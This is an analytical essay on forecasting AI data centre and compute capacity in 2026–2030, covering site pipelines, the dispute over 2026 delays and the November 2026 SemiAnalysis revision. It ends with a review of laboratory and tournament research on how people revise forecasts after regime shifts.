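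Chip forecasts also depend on product plans, which can change suddenly. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 rack would arrive more than a year late, in 2028, because its central circuit board was hard to make without defects. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of its Rubin Ultra chip and kept one with about half the performance. In March, Chiam and colleagues had expected Rubin Ultra to carry roughly four times as much memory as Rubin, so the change affected memory forecasts too. Nvidia planned to sell more of its existing racks to make up the shortfall, so the loss of total supply was much smaller than the delay to one product suggests.

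### From a project list to megawatts

Forecasters also track construction sites through physical and legal traces. SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*. Epoch AI finds sites through news and satellite images, then works out their power, compute and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power, because almost all the power a chip draws turns into heat, and the machines that remove it are often visible on the roof.

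Turning a list of sites into a dated forecast takes several steps:

1. List the sites and remove duplicates.
2. Split each campus into phases, each with its own megawatts.
3. Sort the phases by how far they have got.
4. Replace the developer's opening date with one based on how long similar projects took.
5. Multiply each phase's megawatts by its chance of opening by the date in question, and add up the results.
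6. Convert the total into compute, using the chips likely to be on sale when each phase opens.

For the third step, the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) looks at land, power and permits. A project starts to be credible once it has secured at least two of these, and preferably all three. Deposits on equipment with long delivery times are further evidence. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, looks for cleared land.

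The discount for early announcements can be very large. In this invented example, developers have promised 20 GW for the coming year:

| Stage in January | Promised | Chance of opening by December | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment going in | 3 GW | 90% | 2.7 GW |
| Building going up | 5 GW | 60% | 3.0 GW |
| Land cleared | 2 GW | 20% | 0.4 GW |
| Announcement only | 10 GW | 1% | 0.1 GW |
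| Total | 20 GW | | 6.2 GW |

If 6.2 GW then opens, the forecast was exactly right, even though 69% of the planned capacity missed its date.

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives real discounts for the United States. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027–2030, and Rystad expects 121 GW of it. Splitting the figures by planned date shows how the discount grows with distance:

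| Planned opening | Announced | Expected by the end of 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |

Dates need a discount as well. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it counts on for 2027–28 past its planned year. A site can open only when the last thing it needs has arrived:

opening date = latest of (building, power, permits, equipment, chips)

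If a site needs three inputs, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the site has only a 51% chance of being on time (0.8³). A forecast that takes the most likely date for each input and then uses the latest of those dates is therefore too early.

Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico shows how developers can solve one problem without getting power to a site any sooner. They wanted to run the campus on gas turbines, split into two plants so that each would stay just below the emissions limit for a major source of pollution. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay below it. In April 2026 Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed gas from a pipeline that hadn't been built. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of the site's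 first power to 2029, although Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. By October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice to protect itself against delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

Duplicates are hard to remove because developers pursue more sites than they need. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) puts the cost of leaving delivered hardware without a working site at $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt a year, compared with under $1 million before construction, so backup sites are cheap insurance. A developer who needs five sites must pursue 10 if half succeed and 20 if a quarter do, so worse odds can double the list without increasing expected capacity.

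In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing connection requests for more than 410 GW, mostly from data centres, in a state whose demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the data centre requests as phantom demand.

The equipment queue can absorb cancellations too. Several makers of large electrical equipment have already sold the next three to four years' output of their main products, and buyers pay deposits to hold a place. If one buyer drops out, the next in line takes the slot, so the cancelled site disappears from the list but the transformer still goes to a data centre.

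### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate forecast that shortages of power and grid equipment would delay 30% to 50% of that year's data centre projects. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that, by Sightline's figures, developers had promised at least 16 GW in the United States by the end of 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Since a typical build took 12 to 18 months, taken literally, these figures mean the other 11 GW, or 69%, would be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues put Sightline's total at 12 GW, which would still leave 58% late. Sightline's headline range was therefore lower than its own construction count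 implied.

After Bloomberg covered Sightline's figures in April, several outlets reported that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that the firm's own North American forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves, and by under 5% for space they lease. Their first main objection was that Sightline's count missed a lot of capacity, since the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their second was that nearly all the capacity in doubt consisted of early announcements that SemiAnalysis had never expected in 2026.

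Some of those announcements had little or no construction behind them. Data City in Texas was announced as a 5 GW project, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Some public estimates counted 1.2 GW in 2026 from Cloudburst, another Texas project, although its developer had promised only 50 MW for that year and hadn't begun the building's shell by June.

Both sides could be right, because Sightline was forecasting the share of promised projects that would be late, while SemiAnalysis was reporting changes to a forecast that already allowed for delays. But small revisions don't show that a forecast is accurate, because a forecaster who starts 5 GW too high and ignores bad news will also report very small revisions.

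SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis and another data provider expected to open in the United States. About 2 GW of the 21 hadn't reached land clearing, and several more would have to open earlier than SynMax's median date for them. SynMax left both groups out of its estimate.

Removing the 2 GW is reasonable, but dropping the other group entirely goes too far, because a project whose median date falls just after December still has a fair chance of opening before then. If 4 GW of such projects each have a 30% chance, they add 1.2 GW to the expected total. But some projects with median dates before December will open late. A forecaster should give every project a probability instead of counting it fully or not at all, which could move SynMax's estimate up or down.

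Chip sales don't show which estimate is right either. Suppose the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026, as the earlier extrapolation implies, and 72% goes to the United States. If chips take a quarter to install, about 19 million H100e would start running there during the year. At 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e per gigawatt, they would need 14 to 21 GW, which spans the range from SynMax's low figure to SemiAnalysis's figure. Ordinary cloud computing also needs some of the new capacity.

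### What developers have built so far

The 2026 total won't be known until the year is over, but forecasts for several sites can already be checked. SemiAnalysis has done well on the delays it has chosen to describe. It warned that Core Scientific would miss its target of delivering 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, after satellite images of the Denton campus in Texas showed buildings without cooling equipment. Epoch AI separately estimates that Denton's capacity rose from 40,000 H100e on the last day of 2025 to 130,000 less than two months later, which means much of it was only slightly late.

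A site that the cloud company Nebius uses in New Jersey was further behind. Its developer promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. The building went up quickly, but installing the machinery took much longer. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 or 11 months fast for the industry. Assuming the usual construction time would have produced a much more accurate forecast than trusting the announcement.

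SemiAnalysis selected these examples, so they are favourable to it. A fair score needs every forecast made on a given date, including forecasts for sites that opened on time. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* uses a broader sample of 168 projects totalling 11 GW. These projects average only about 65 MW, so accuracy on them may not carry over to campuses of a gigawatt or more.

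### The largest site as a small back-test

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of sites with past and expected capacity, which makes it possible to compare a trend with a site-by-site forecast. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The last column below continues that trend from Epoch AI's fitted starting value:

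| Date | Largest site | H100e | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 780,000 |
| July 2026, expected | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 880,000 |
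| October 2027, expected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| November 2027, expected | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| January 2028, expected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

The record rises in steps because each building adds a large amount of capacity all at once when it opens. It stayed at 100,000 H100e for more than five months, until mid-February 2025, then doubled in a day. The trend was about 70% too high just before that step and 14% too low just after. For a single site, the opening date of the next building matters more than the growth rate.

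By November 2026 Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data centre, as Epoch AI had expected in June (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). The timing also looks right, since it had about 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026, though that estimate is also Epoch AI's. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* quotes Elon Musk as saying 550,000 chips were running there by September 25. If they are Blackwells, that is about 1.4 million H100e.

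The June site list's forecast of the record's size became less accurate within a few months. The list showed no record above 1.1 million H100e until October 2027, but Colossus 2 has since reached about 1.5 million. The seven-month trend gives 1.3 to 1.4 million for November, so it was closer by then, although the site list had been closer in July.

SpaceX built one recent expansion of Colossus 2 in about five months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, while most developers aim for 8 to 12. If a forecast looks further ahead than the shortest construction time, buildings that weren't on the site list can open before the forecast period ends. Site lists are therefore likely to overestimate capacity over the next few months, because some projects slip, and underestimate it over the next few years, because some projects aren't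 listed yet.

The June list as a whole shows the same pattern. Its sites had a combined capacity of about 7.7 million H100e in early June, which would reach 12.8 million by the end of 2026 on Epoch AI's expected dates. That is a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the same as the recent rate for the world's chip additions. From the end of 2026 to January 1, 2028, growth on the list slows to 2.1-fold. Part of this apparent slowdown probably comes from sites that developers had yet to announce.

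Five sites account for about half of the growth expected between June and December, and QTS Cedar Rapids alone accounts for almost a fifth. Epoch AI expected that site to go from zero to 990,000 H100e on November 15, so a two-month delay would noticeably lower the year-end total. Epoch AI describes its milestones as the earliest dates by which it expects a site to reach each level.

Google's Omaha site is a second check. In the June list, it was forecast to stay at 140,000 H100e until January 2027, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put it at 199,000 in early September. Google may have installed chips early, or Epoch AI may have changed its estimate of which chips are there. Two sites are too few to measure Epoch AI's accuracy, especially when neither was late.

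Lists like this one also need cleaning before anyone adds them up. A leftover test entry in the June table repeats Omaha's figures line by line. The coverage of such lists also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in November 2025, which held about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the hub's database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's compute. Its total grew nearly sixfold in that time, while the world's stock only a little more than doubled.

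### The revision of November 13, 2026

In the autumn of 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argued that many published figures for the AI buildout were too small (Kantrowitz, in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*), and the firm ran a headline predicting 50 GW of new data centres in 2027 (SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026)). On November 13, eleven days after its previous release, the firm sharply cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators.

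456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, and EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) report the new figures. TMTPost's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* gives the old one for 2030, and the percentage cuts imply the others:

| | Old forecast | New forecast | Cut | New growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about $392 billion | $392 billion | about 0 | |
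| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | 19% | 60% |
| 2028 | about $1,050 billion | $758 billion | 28% | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 41% | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,531 billion | $923 billion | 40% | 16% |

The cuts total about $1.6 trillion. They widen until 2029 and then stay nearly constant, so SemiAnalysis in effect forecast slower growth for three years, followed by yearly increases about as large as before the cuts. Forecast spending still more than doubles between 2026 and 2030.

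SemiAnalysis gave three reasons. Frontier AI labs had added revenue more slowly in the third quarter, so it lowered its forecast of their compute purchases to what their revenue could support. Lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, particularly about sites without a large cloud company as a customer. And the midterm elections had delayed 5.8 GW of American capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though it gave this less weight than the other two reasons.

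#### How much of the cut is compute?

As with the memory market, a forecaster of compute needs the quantity behind the spending. SemiAnalysis measured quantity by silicon area, the total area of the logic dies in the accelerators. Over 2026–2030 it cut this by only 17%. For 2030 alone, area fell by 15% and spending by 40%:

0.60 (spending) = 0.85 (area) × 0.71 (spending per unit of area)

Lower spending per unit of silicon area accounts for about two-thirds of the 2030 cut, measured in logarithms. SemiAnalysis expects memory to get cheaper and Nvidia to accept lower margins as competition increases. It cut the assumed price of one future Nvidia chip, Feynman Next, from $191,000 to $118,000. The 15% reduction in silicon is much smaller than the headline cut, and is equivalent to about four months' growth at the 57% rate SemiAnalysis still expects for 2029.

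This explanation doesn't work for 2028. SemiAnalysis cut the amount of high-bandwidth memory in its 2028 forecast by 30%, slightly more than it cut forecast spending. By that measure, lower quantity explains the entire reduction. The revision therefore matters more to someone planning to rent compute in 2028 than to someone planning for 2030.

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI chips' power demand in 2030 by 34%, according to UDN's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*. About 60% of the cut came from assuming that each chip would draw less power, rather than that fewer chips would be sold. If chips that draw less power also do less work, total compute will be more than 15% below the earlier forecast.

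The cuts varied widely by supplier. Nvidia accounted for two-thirds of the lost silicon, and SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of computing revenue from Nvidia's chips by 22% for 2027 and 66% for 2030. It did not change its forecasts for the number of Broadcom chips or for Amazon's Trainium in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom can guarantee its customers' borrowing, whereas Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies that now struggle to borrow. By late November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 was close to 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

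#### Newman's objection

Daniel Newman, who heads the research firm Futurum, doubted that the three reasons justified such a large revision. Ten days earlier, SemiAnalysis had called SpaceX's target of about 13 GW in 2027 achievable and identified more than 9 GW of sites for it. Asianet Newsable quotes Newman asking whether "demand in the past 10 days has been completely nuked". He thinks that plans for 2027 and most of 2028 are largely settled and that demand for compute to run models and agents will keep rising.

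He has a point about the timing, because the third quarter had ended a month before the earlier release, and SemiAnalysis could already have known about at least some of the slowdown in revenue. Chip shares had also fallen by 20% before the November 3 election, according to ITWeb. The election was the clearest new event between the two releases, but SemiAnalysis gave it less weight than its other reason. The cut to the forecast was probably overdue, rather than a response to demand collapsing in eleven days.

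Newman's view of 2027 and 2028 is harder to reconcile with the new forecast, but the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. SemiAnalysis left 2026 almost unchanged and made its largest cuts for 2029 and 2030, which Newman also considers open to negotiation. The very stable forecast that SemiAnalysis defended in June was for the end of 2026, and most of the capacity due to open by then was already under construction. Supply-chain forecasts can be stable for the coming year but unstable three years ahead, because the later sites still need lenders.

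Newman also asked how much demand came from Chinese customers paying high prices, which the revision didn't explicitly address. An analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES has since estimated that China provides 15–25% of Nvidia's data centre business when smuggling, Chinese-owned sites abroad and rented foreign compute are included, compared with the 2.2% Nvidia reports.

### What other forecasters changed

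New United States export rules soon gave forecasters another reason to revise. The rules require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and make data centres report who rents their compute. On December 1 DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 shipments by 500,000 chips, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES expected no effect on 2026 sales, because Nvidia still had more orders than it could fill and could supply other customers instead.

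TrendForce, another Taiwanese research firm, lowered its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2027 from 36% to nearly 30%. It cited the export rules, the election, more cautious spending by cloud companies and shortages of parts, as UDN's *研調：美國晶片管制、資料中心建置變數 AI 供應鏈成長動能承壓* reported on December 4. It expects growth of about 10% in 2028 and a return to steady growth in 2029, whereas SemiAnalysis forecasts that spending will almost stall that year.

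| Forecaster | Quantity | Cut for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Spending on accelerators | 19% |
| SemiAnalysis | Power drawn by Nvidia's chips | 14% |
| DIGITIMES | Number of Nvidia chips shipped | about 5% |
| TrendForce | Number of AI servers shipped | about 4% |

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast much more than the others did, and price doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since its power figure also fell by 14%. The forecasts measure different things, so averaging the percentages in the table would produce a number with no clear meaning. For example, DIGITIMES expects total industry accelerator shipments to grow by 65% in 2027, to 26 million, which is more than twice TrendForce's growth rate for servers.

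Estimates of the election's effect vary as much. Texas, Georgia and Ohio hold more than 40% of planned American capacity, and voters in all three backed candidates critical of data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. The bank UBS thought that construction pauses could put around 30% of expected 2028 additions in the United States at risk. Rystad Energy expects much smaller delays, because only 16% of the planned capacity it counts on still needs approval:

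| What Texas does | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| No new pause on permits | about 1 GW nationwide |
| Pause until September 2027 | about 3 GW, or as little as 1.5 GW if developers file early |
| Pauses for another year | over 10 GW |

Even the longest pause would lower American capacity at the end of 2029 by only 4%, from 177 to 170 GW, and the effect would be temporary, since Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. Tougher terms for grid connections could last longer. From January, Virginia will require data centres to commit to 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. This will mainly deter speculative projects, most of which Rystad had already left out of its forecast.

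Forecasters can prepare for the Texas decision by treating three dates as triggers of the kind described earlier and using Rystad's estimates to set the size of any revision. ERCOT's audit report on large connections is due by December 10, the state's utility regulator meets on December 17, and the incoming governor has promised a new pause from January 19.

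## Experiments on how people revise forecasts after a shift

The forecasters who cut their 2027 figures in late 2026 had to judge how much the latest news mattered, and nobody can check those judgements until 2027 is over. Experimenters can check a revision immediately in a laboratory, because they generate the series and can calculate the best revision after every reading.

### Two urns and a hidden switch

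*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) introduced the task that later studies copied. A computer draws balls one at a time from an urn that holds mostly red balls. Before any draw, it may switch permanently to an urn that holds mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants state the probability that the switch has happened. Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours from 60:40, which makes each ball weak evidence, to 90:10. The chance of a switch and the colour mix stayed on the screen throughout.

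In the first experiment, 40 people recruited at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. They could gain or lose up to 10 cents per answer under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. They earned $11.62 on average, compared with the $14.23 that perfect calculation would have earned.

Participants took account of the switch rate and the colour mix, but not enough. Where switches were most common and the balls most informative, a blue ball should have raised the probability by 23 percentage points, but the median answer rose by 12, a shortfall of 11 points. Where switches were rarest and the balls least informative, the correct rise was 6 points and the median answer rose by 2, a shortfall of 4. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, so the experiment is weak evidence for outright overreaction.

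In another experiment, fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning 9 cents per correct answer. They changed their predictions 42% more often than someone who calculated the odds perfectly would have. They should have started predicting blue once the chance that the balls were coming from the blue urn passed 50%. When switches between urns were rare and the balls revealed little about which urn was in use, participants started predicting blue when that chance was only 11% on average. When switches were common and the balls were informative, they waited until it was 90%.

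Massey and Wu call the cause system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal, such as a run of blue balls, and too little to the system that produced it, meaning the switch rate and the reliability of each ball. They therefore respond too similarly across settings, underreacting when a strong response is warranted and overreacting when a weak one is.

Random error could produce a similar pattern, because someone whose correct answer is close to 100% can hardly err upward. To rule this out, Massey and Wu gave 32 students sequences from different settings that had the same correct answer. For example, the chance of a switch is 41% after three red balls and then three blue ones, with a 60:40 mix and a 5% switch rate, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with an 80:20 mix and a 15% switch rate. The bias remained. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between settings went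 in the direction that system neglect predicts.

### One surprising quarter

The same calculation applies to a compute forecaster. Suppose additions of AI chips have grown at a steady rate but may at some point move to a faster one for good. Call a quarter surprising if additions beat the forecast by a set margin. With clear data, 10% of quarters are surprising at the old rate and 90% at the new one, so a surprising quarter multiplies the odds of a shift by 9. With noisy data the shares are 40% and 60%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. If *h* is the chance of a shift each quarter, and the old rate certainly held until now,

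odds of a shift = *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) × 9 (or × 1.5)

With clear data and *h* = 10%, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%. With *h* = 1%, they are 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, a probability of about 8%.

Predicting people's answers with the formula requires the numbers they act on. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) estimated these numbers by repeating the urn task with 30 people in a brain scanner. On average, participants treated a switch rate of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and a rate of 10% as if it were 6.5%. They treated evidence worth a factor of 1.5 as if it were worth 2.0, and evidence worth 9 as if it were worth only 3.5. Using these averages in the formula gives the predicted answers below. The figures for two quarters also allow for a shift that began only in the second quarter.

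| Chance of a shift | Data | One surprising quarter: correct | Predicted answer | Two in a row: correct | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a quarter | Noisy | 1% | 7% | 4% | 19% |
| 1% a quarter | Clear | 8% | 12% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% a quarter | Noisy | 14% | 12% | 31% | 30% |
| 10% a quarter | Clear | 50% | 20% | 92% | 54% |

After one quarter, the correct answers range from 1% to 50%, but the predicted answers range only from 7% to 20%. If the old growth rate was 2.5 times a year and the new one would be 3.75, averaging the two in logarithms with the last row's correct weight of 50% on the new rate gives a growth forecast of 3.06. The predicted weight of 20% gives 2.71, which makes the forecast of next year's additions about 12% too low. In the first row, the predicted answer makes the growth forecast about 2% too high.

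It isn't clear which rows describe AI compute, because we can't tell from the historical record described earlier whether the yearly chance of a 1.5-fold jump is 5% or 30%. Those chances equal 1.3% and 8.5% a quarter, nearly the full range between the table's two settings. The growth data are also fairly noisy. With the quarterly σ of 0.075 used earlier, a quarter exactly on the 3.75 path is only about 2.5 times as likely under that growth rate as under the old one. Judging by the experiments, forecasters would overreact to evidence of that strength if shifts are rare and underreact if they are common, so a forecaster who doesn't know how often shifts happen can't tell which mistake to guard against.

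### Temporary noise and lasting change

People in the urn task estimate a probability, but compute forecasters mostly have to predict a quantity. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) tested quantity forecasts in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*. Students forecast the next value of a simulated demand series and earned more for greater accuracy. Each period had a temporary shock of typical size *n*, which affected only that period, and a lasting shock of typical size *c*, which also moved all later values. Kremer and colleagues used all six combinations of *n* at 10 or 40 and *c* at 0, 10 or 40.

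The best response is to move the forecast by a fixed share α of the latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual − old forecast)

α = 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*)), where *W* = *c*²/*n*²

If there are no lasting shocks, *W* and α are zero, and the forecaster should ignore forecast errors. If lasting and temporary shocks are the same size, α is 0.62. With *c* = 40 and *n* = 10, α is 0.94, so a reading 100 above the forecast should raise the next forecast by 94.

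*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated two of the six settings online at two universities, with 274 students in total. The original study had 43 participants in each setting.

| Share of the error that people acted on | No lasting shocks (*c* = 0, *n* = 10) | Large lasting shocks (*c* = 40, *n* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0.94 |
| Original study | 0.39 | 0.70 |
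| Texas at Dallas | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Michigan | 0.29 | 0.79 |

New teams therefore found both biases again in new participants. The test of the urn results was less independent, because George Wu worked on both the original study and the 2026 one.

The replications are the better evidence for underreaction. In the original data, participants facing large lasting shocks also added about 31% of the latest change in demand to their forecasts, as if part of each level shift were the start of a trend. Adding that to the 0.70 would put their first response to a jump close to the best one. This added response to the latest change was near zero at both replication sites.

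Kremer and colleagues found that misjudged revisions reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones. Under the formula without the extra terms, using a share of 0.39 where zero is right raises the root mean squared error by 11%, because the forecaster keeps responding to noise. Using 0.70 where 0.94 is right raises it by only 3%, because most of the error in that setting comes from unpredictable new shocks.

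### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Outside the laboratory, the most evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament on world affairs from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of its forecasters, who worked alone on 481 questions and could revise their probabilities at any time. They received gift certificates of $150 or $250 a season for answering enough questions. Accuracy earned them a place on a leaderboard but no money.

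The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision. Atanasov and colleagues measured the size and frequency of revisions on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a question couldn't affect both measures. They used the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43. The two mixed groups scored 0.37 and 0.39.

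The same data contradict the idea that forecasters should revise less. The people who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. In the last third of the time a question was open, step size no longer predicted accuracy. How often people revised had no relation to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones.

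Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking every revision by 30% made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. A second test found that forecasts fluctuated more than a consistent Bayesian's would. Both results can be true if people moved back and forth too much on minor news and too little towards the eventual answer.

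### Do small steps work when the world jumps?

The evidence here is much weaker. Of the questions, 73% asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and it usually didn't. The right forecast then drifts down a little each week as time runs out, which favours people who revise in small steps. On these questions, an increase of one standard deviation in step size worsened the standardised score by 0.087. On the rest, the effect was 0.028, with a standard error of 0.022, so it could easily be zero.

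In the main text, Atanasov and colleagues nevertheless describe the link as significant in every such check, and argue that it would hold if more questions had ended in change. Their appendix gives little support for that. The second group is a poor test in any case, because it mixes questions that ended in change with others where timing didn't matter or there was no status quo, and only 165 forecasters answered enough of its questions. Atanasov and colleagues concede that the result may not carry over to fields where large shifts are common, such as clinical trials, in which a single announcement can settle the question.

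Parts of compute forecasting resemble clinical trials. When Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 within a month, the right response was to raise the company's expected capacity immediately by close to the full size of the site. Revising in several small steps would have kept the forecast wrong for longer. Forecasts of world capacity in 2030 are more like the tournament's usual questions, because the evidence arrives in small pieces. For both, it seems safest to copy the habit of checking often and let the evidence determine the size of each revision.

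*Small steps to accuracy* cites a contrary result from business. Fildes and colleagues (2009) found that when supply-chain experts adjusted a model's forecasts, small changes made the forecasts worse and large ones improved them. A small change may only show that the expert was paying attention, while a large one more often reflects information missing from the model.

### Remedies

Telling forecasters how often shifts happen did not eliminate system neglect in the urn experiments. Participants saw the rate on screen for every sequence and still showed the bias. Stating the rate may have reduced it, but the experiments had no comparison group that went without this information.

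Practice has mixed effects. Massey and Wu's participants were told after each sequence whether and when the switch had occurred. They improved during roughly the first quarter of the session, then stopped improving. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found large gains from experience in some of 12 settings and virtually none in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was. *Remediating system neglect in judgmental demand forecasting* (Vinakota, 2023) tested four interventions against the bias in an online version of the demand task. The simplest one, which required the least thought, worked best.

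More elaborate help may have failed because people doubt their own calculations more than they ignore the system. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe this idea, which Enke and Graeber proposed in 2023 and is called cognitive uncertainty. Someone unsure of the best answer may stay near a middling one in every setting, which would look just like system neglect. Such a person would gain little from reminders but would benefit from a spreadsheet that does the calculation.

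Training has the best experimental support. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to roughly an hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by 8–10% in each season. Trained forecasters made revisions 12% smaller than untrained forecasters did, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the accuracy gain to this difference, although the course didn't tell forecasters to make smaller revisions. Because the course taught all the topics together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

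Another option is to let people correct a model's forecast. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. So the merchants knew something that was missing from the algorithm's inputs. The experiment covered ordinary trading and didn't isolate what happened after a shift.

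None of these studies tested update rules written in advance, such as the triggers described earlier, but Kremer's task shows how such rules can fail. A forecaster could fix the share at 0.62, which is right when lasting and temporary shocks are the same size. In the setting with no lasting shocks, this rule would raise the root mean squared error by 20%, compared with 11% for the students' own responses. With large lasting shocks, it would raise the error by 6%, compared with 3%. A rule can therefore do worse than unaided judgement if it is based on the wrong rate of change. When the rate is unknown, a forecaster can write down one revision that assumes shifts are rare and another that assumes they are common before the reading arrives, and publish both if they differ much.

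People usually make their forecast ranges too narrow. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, reports that requiring people to assign probabilities to extreme outcomes reduces this error. For example, a forecaster who expects next year's compute additions to double would also have to estimate the chance that they fall by half.

### How far laboratory series resemble compute data

The largest difference is that participants in the urn task knew the rate of shifts and the reliability of each signal. Compute forecasters have to estimate both from a few years of data, so they could make larger errors than the students did, in either direction.

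The kinds of change differ too. An urn switches at most once. Kremer's series has a lasting shock of similar typical size in every period, which is why correcting by one fixed share of each miss works best. Compute has mostly ordinary quarters and an occasional large jump, so the best response is to ignore most of a small miss if it is probably noise and to accept nearly all of a large one once measurement error is ruled out. Neither task included a lasting change in the growth rate, which causes the largest forecast errors over several years when misjudged.

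Compute forecasters can also investigate why a number changed, while the students had only the balls to go on. An analyst who sees chip shipments double can find out whether a new model went on sale or a stockpile was released. Knowing the cause should reduce both biases, but none of these experiments measured by how much. But the students received their readings promptly and without error, while Epoch AI sometimes revises chip estimates by a third.

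Finally, blue balls were neither good nor bad news for the participants. An analyst whose clients own chip shares, or a company that has already ordered the chips, may find a rise easier to believe than a fall. Massey and Wu expected people with a stake in the old regime to react more slowly to its end, but they didn't test this. So the experiments give no reason to expect that forecasters in practice treat upward and downward surprises equally, even though the correct formulas are the same for both.
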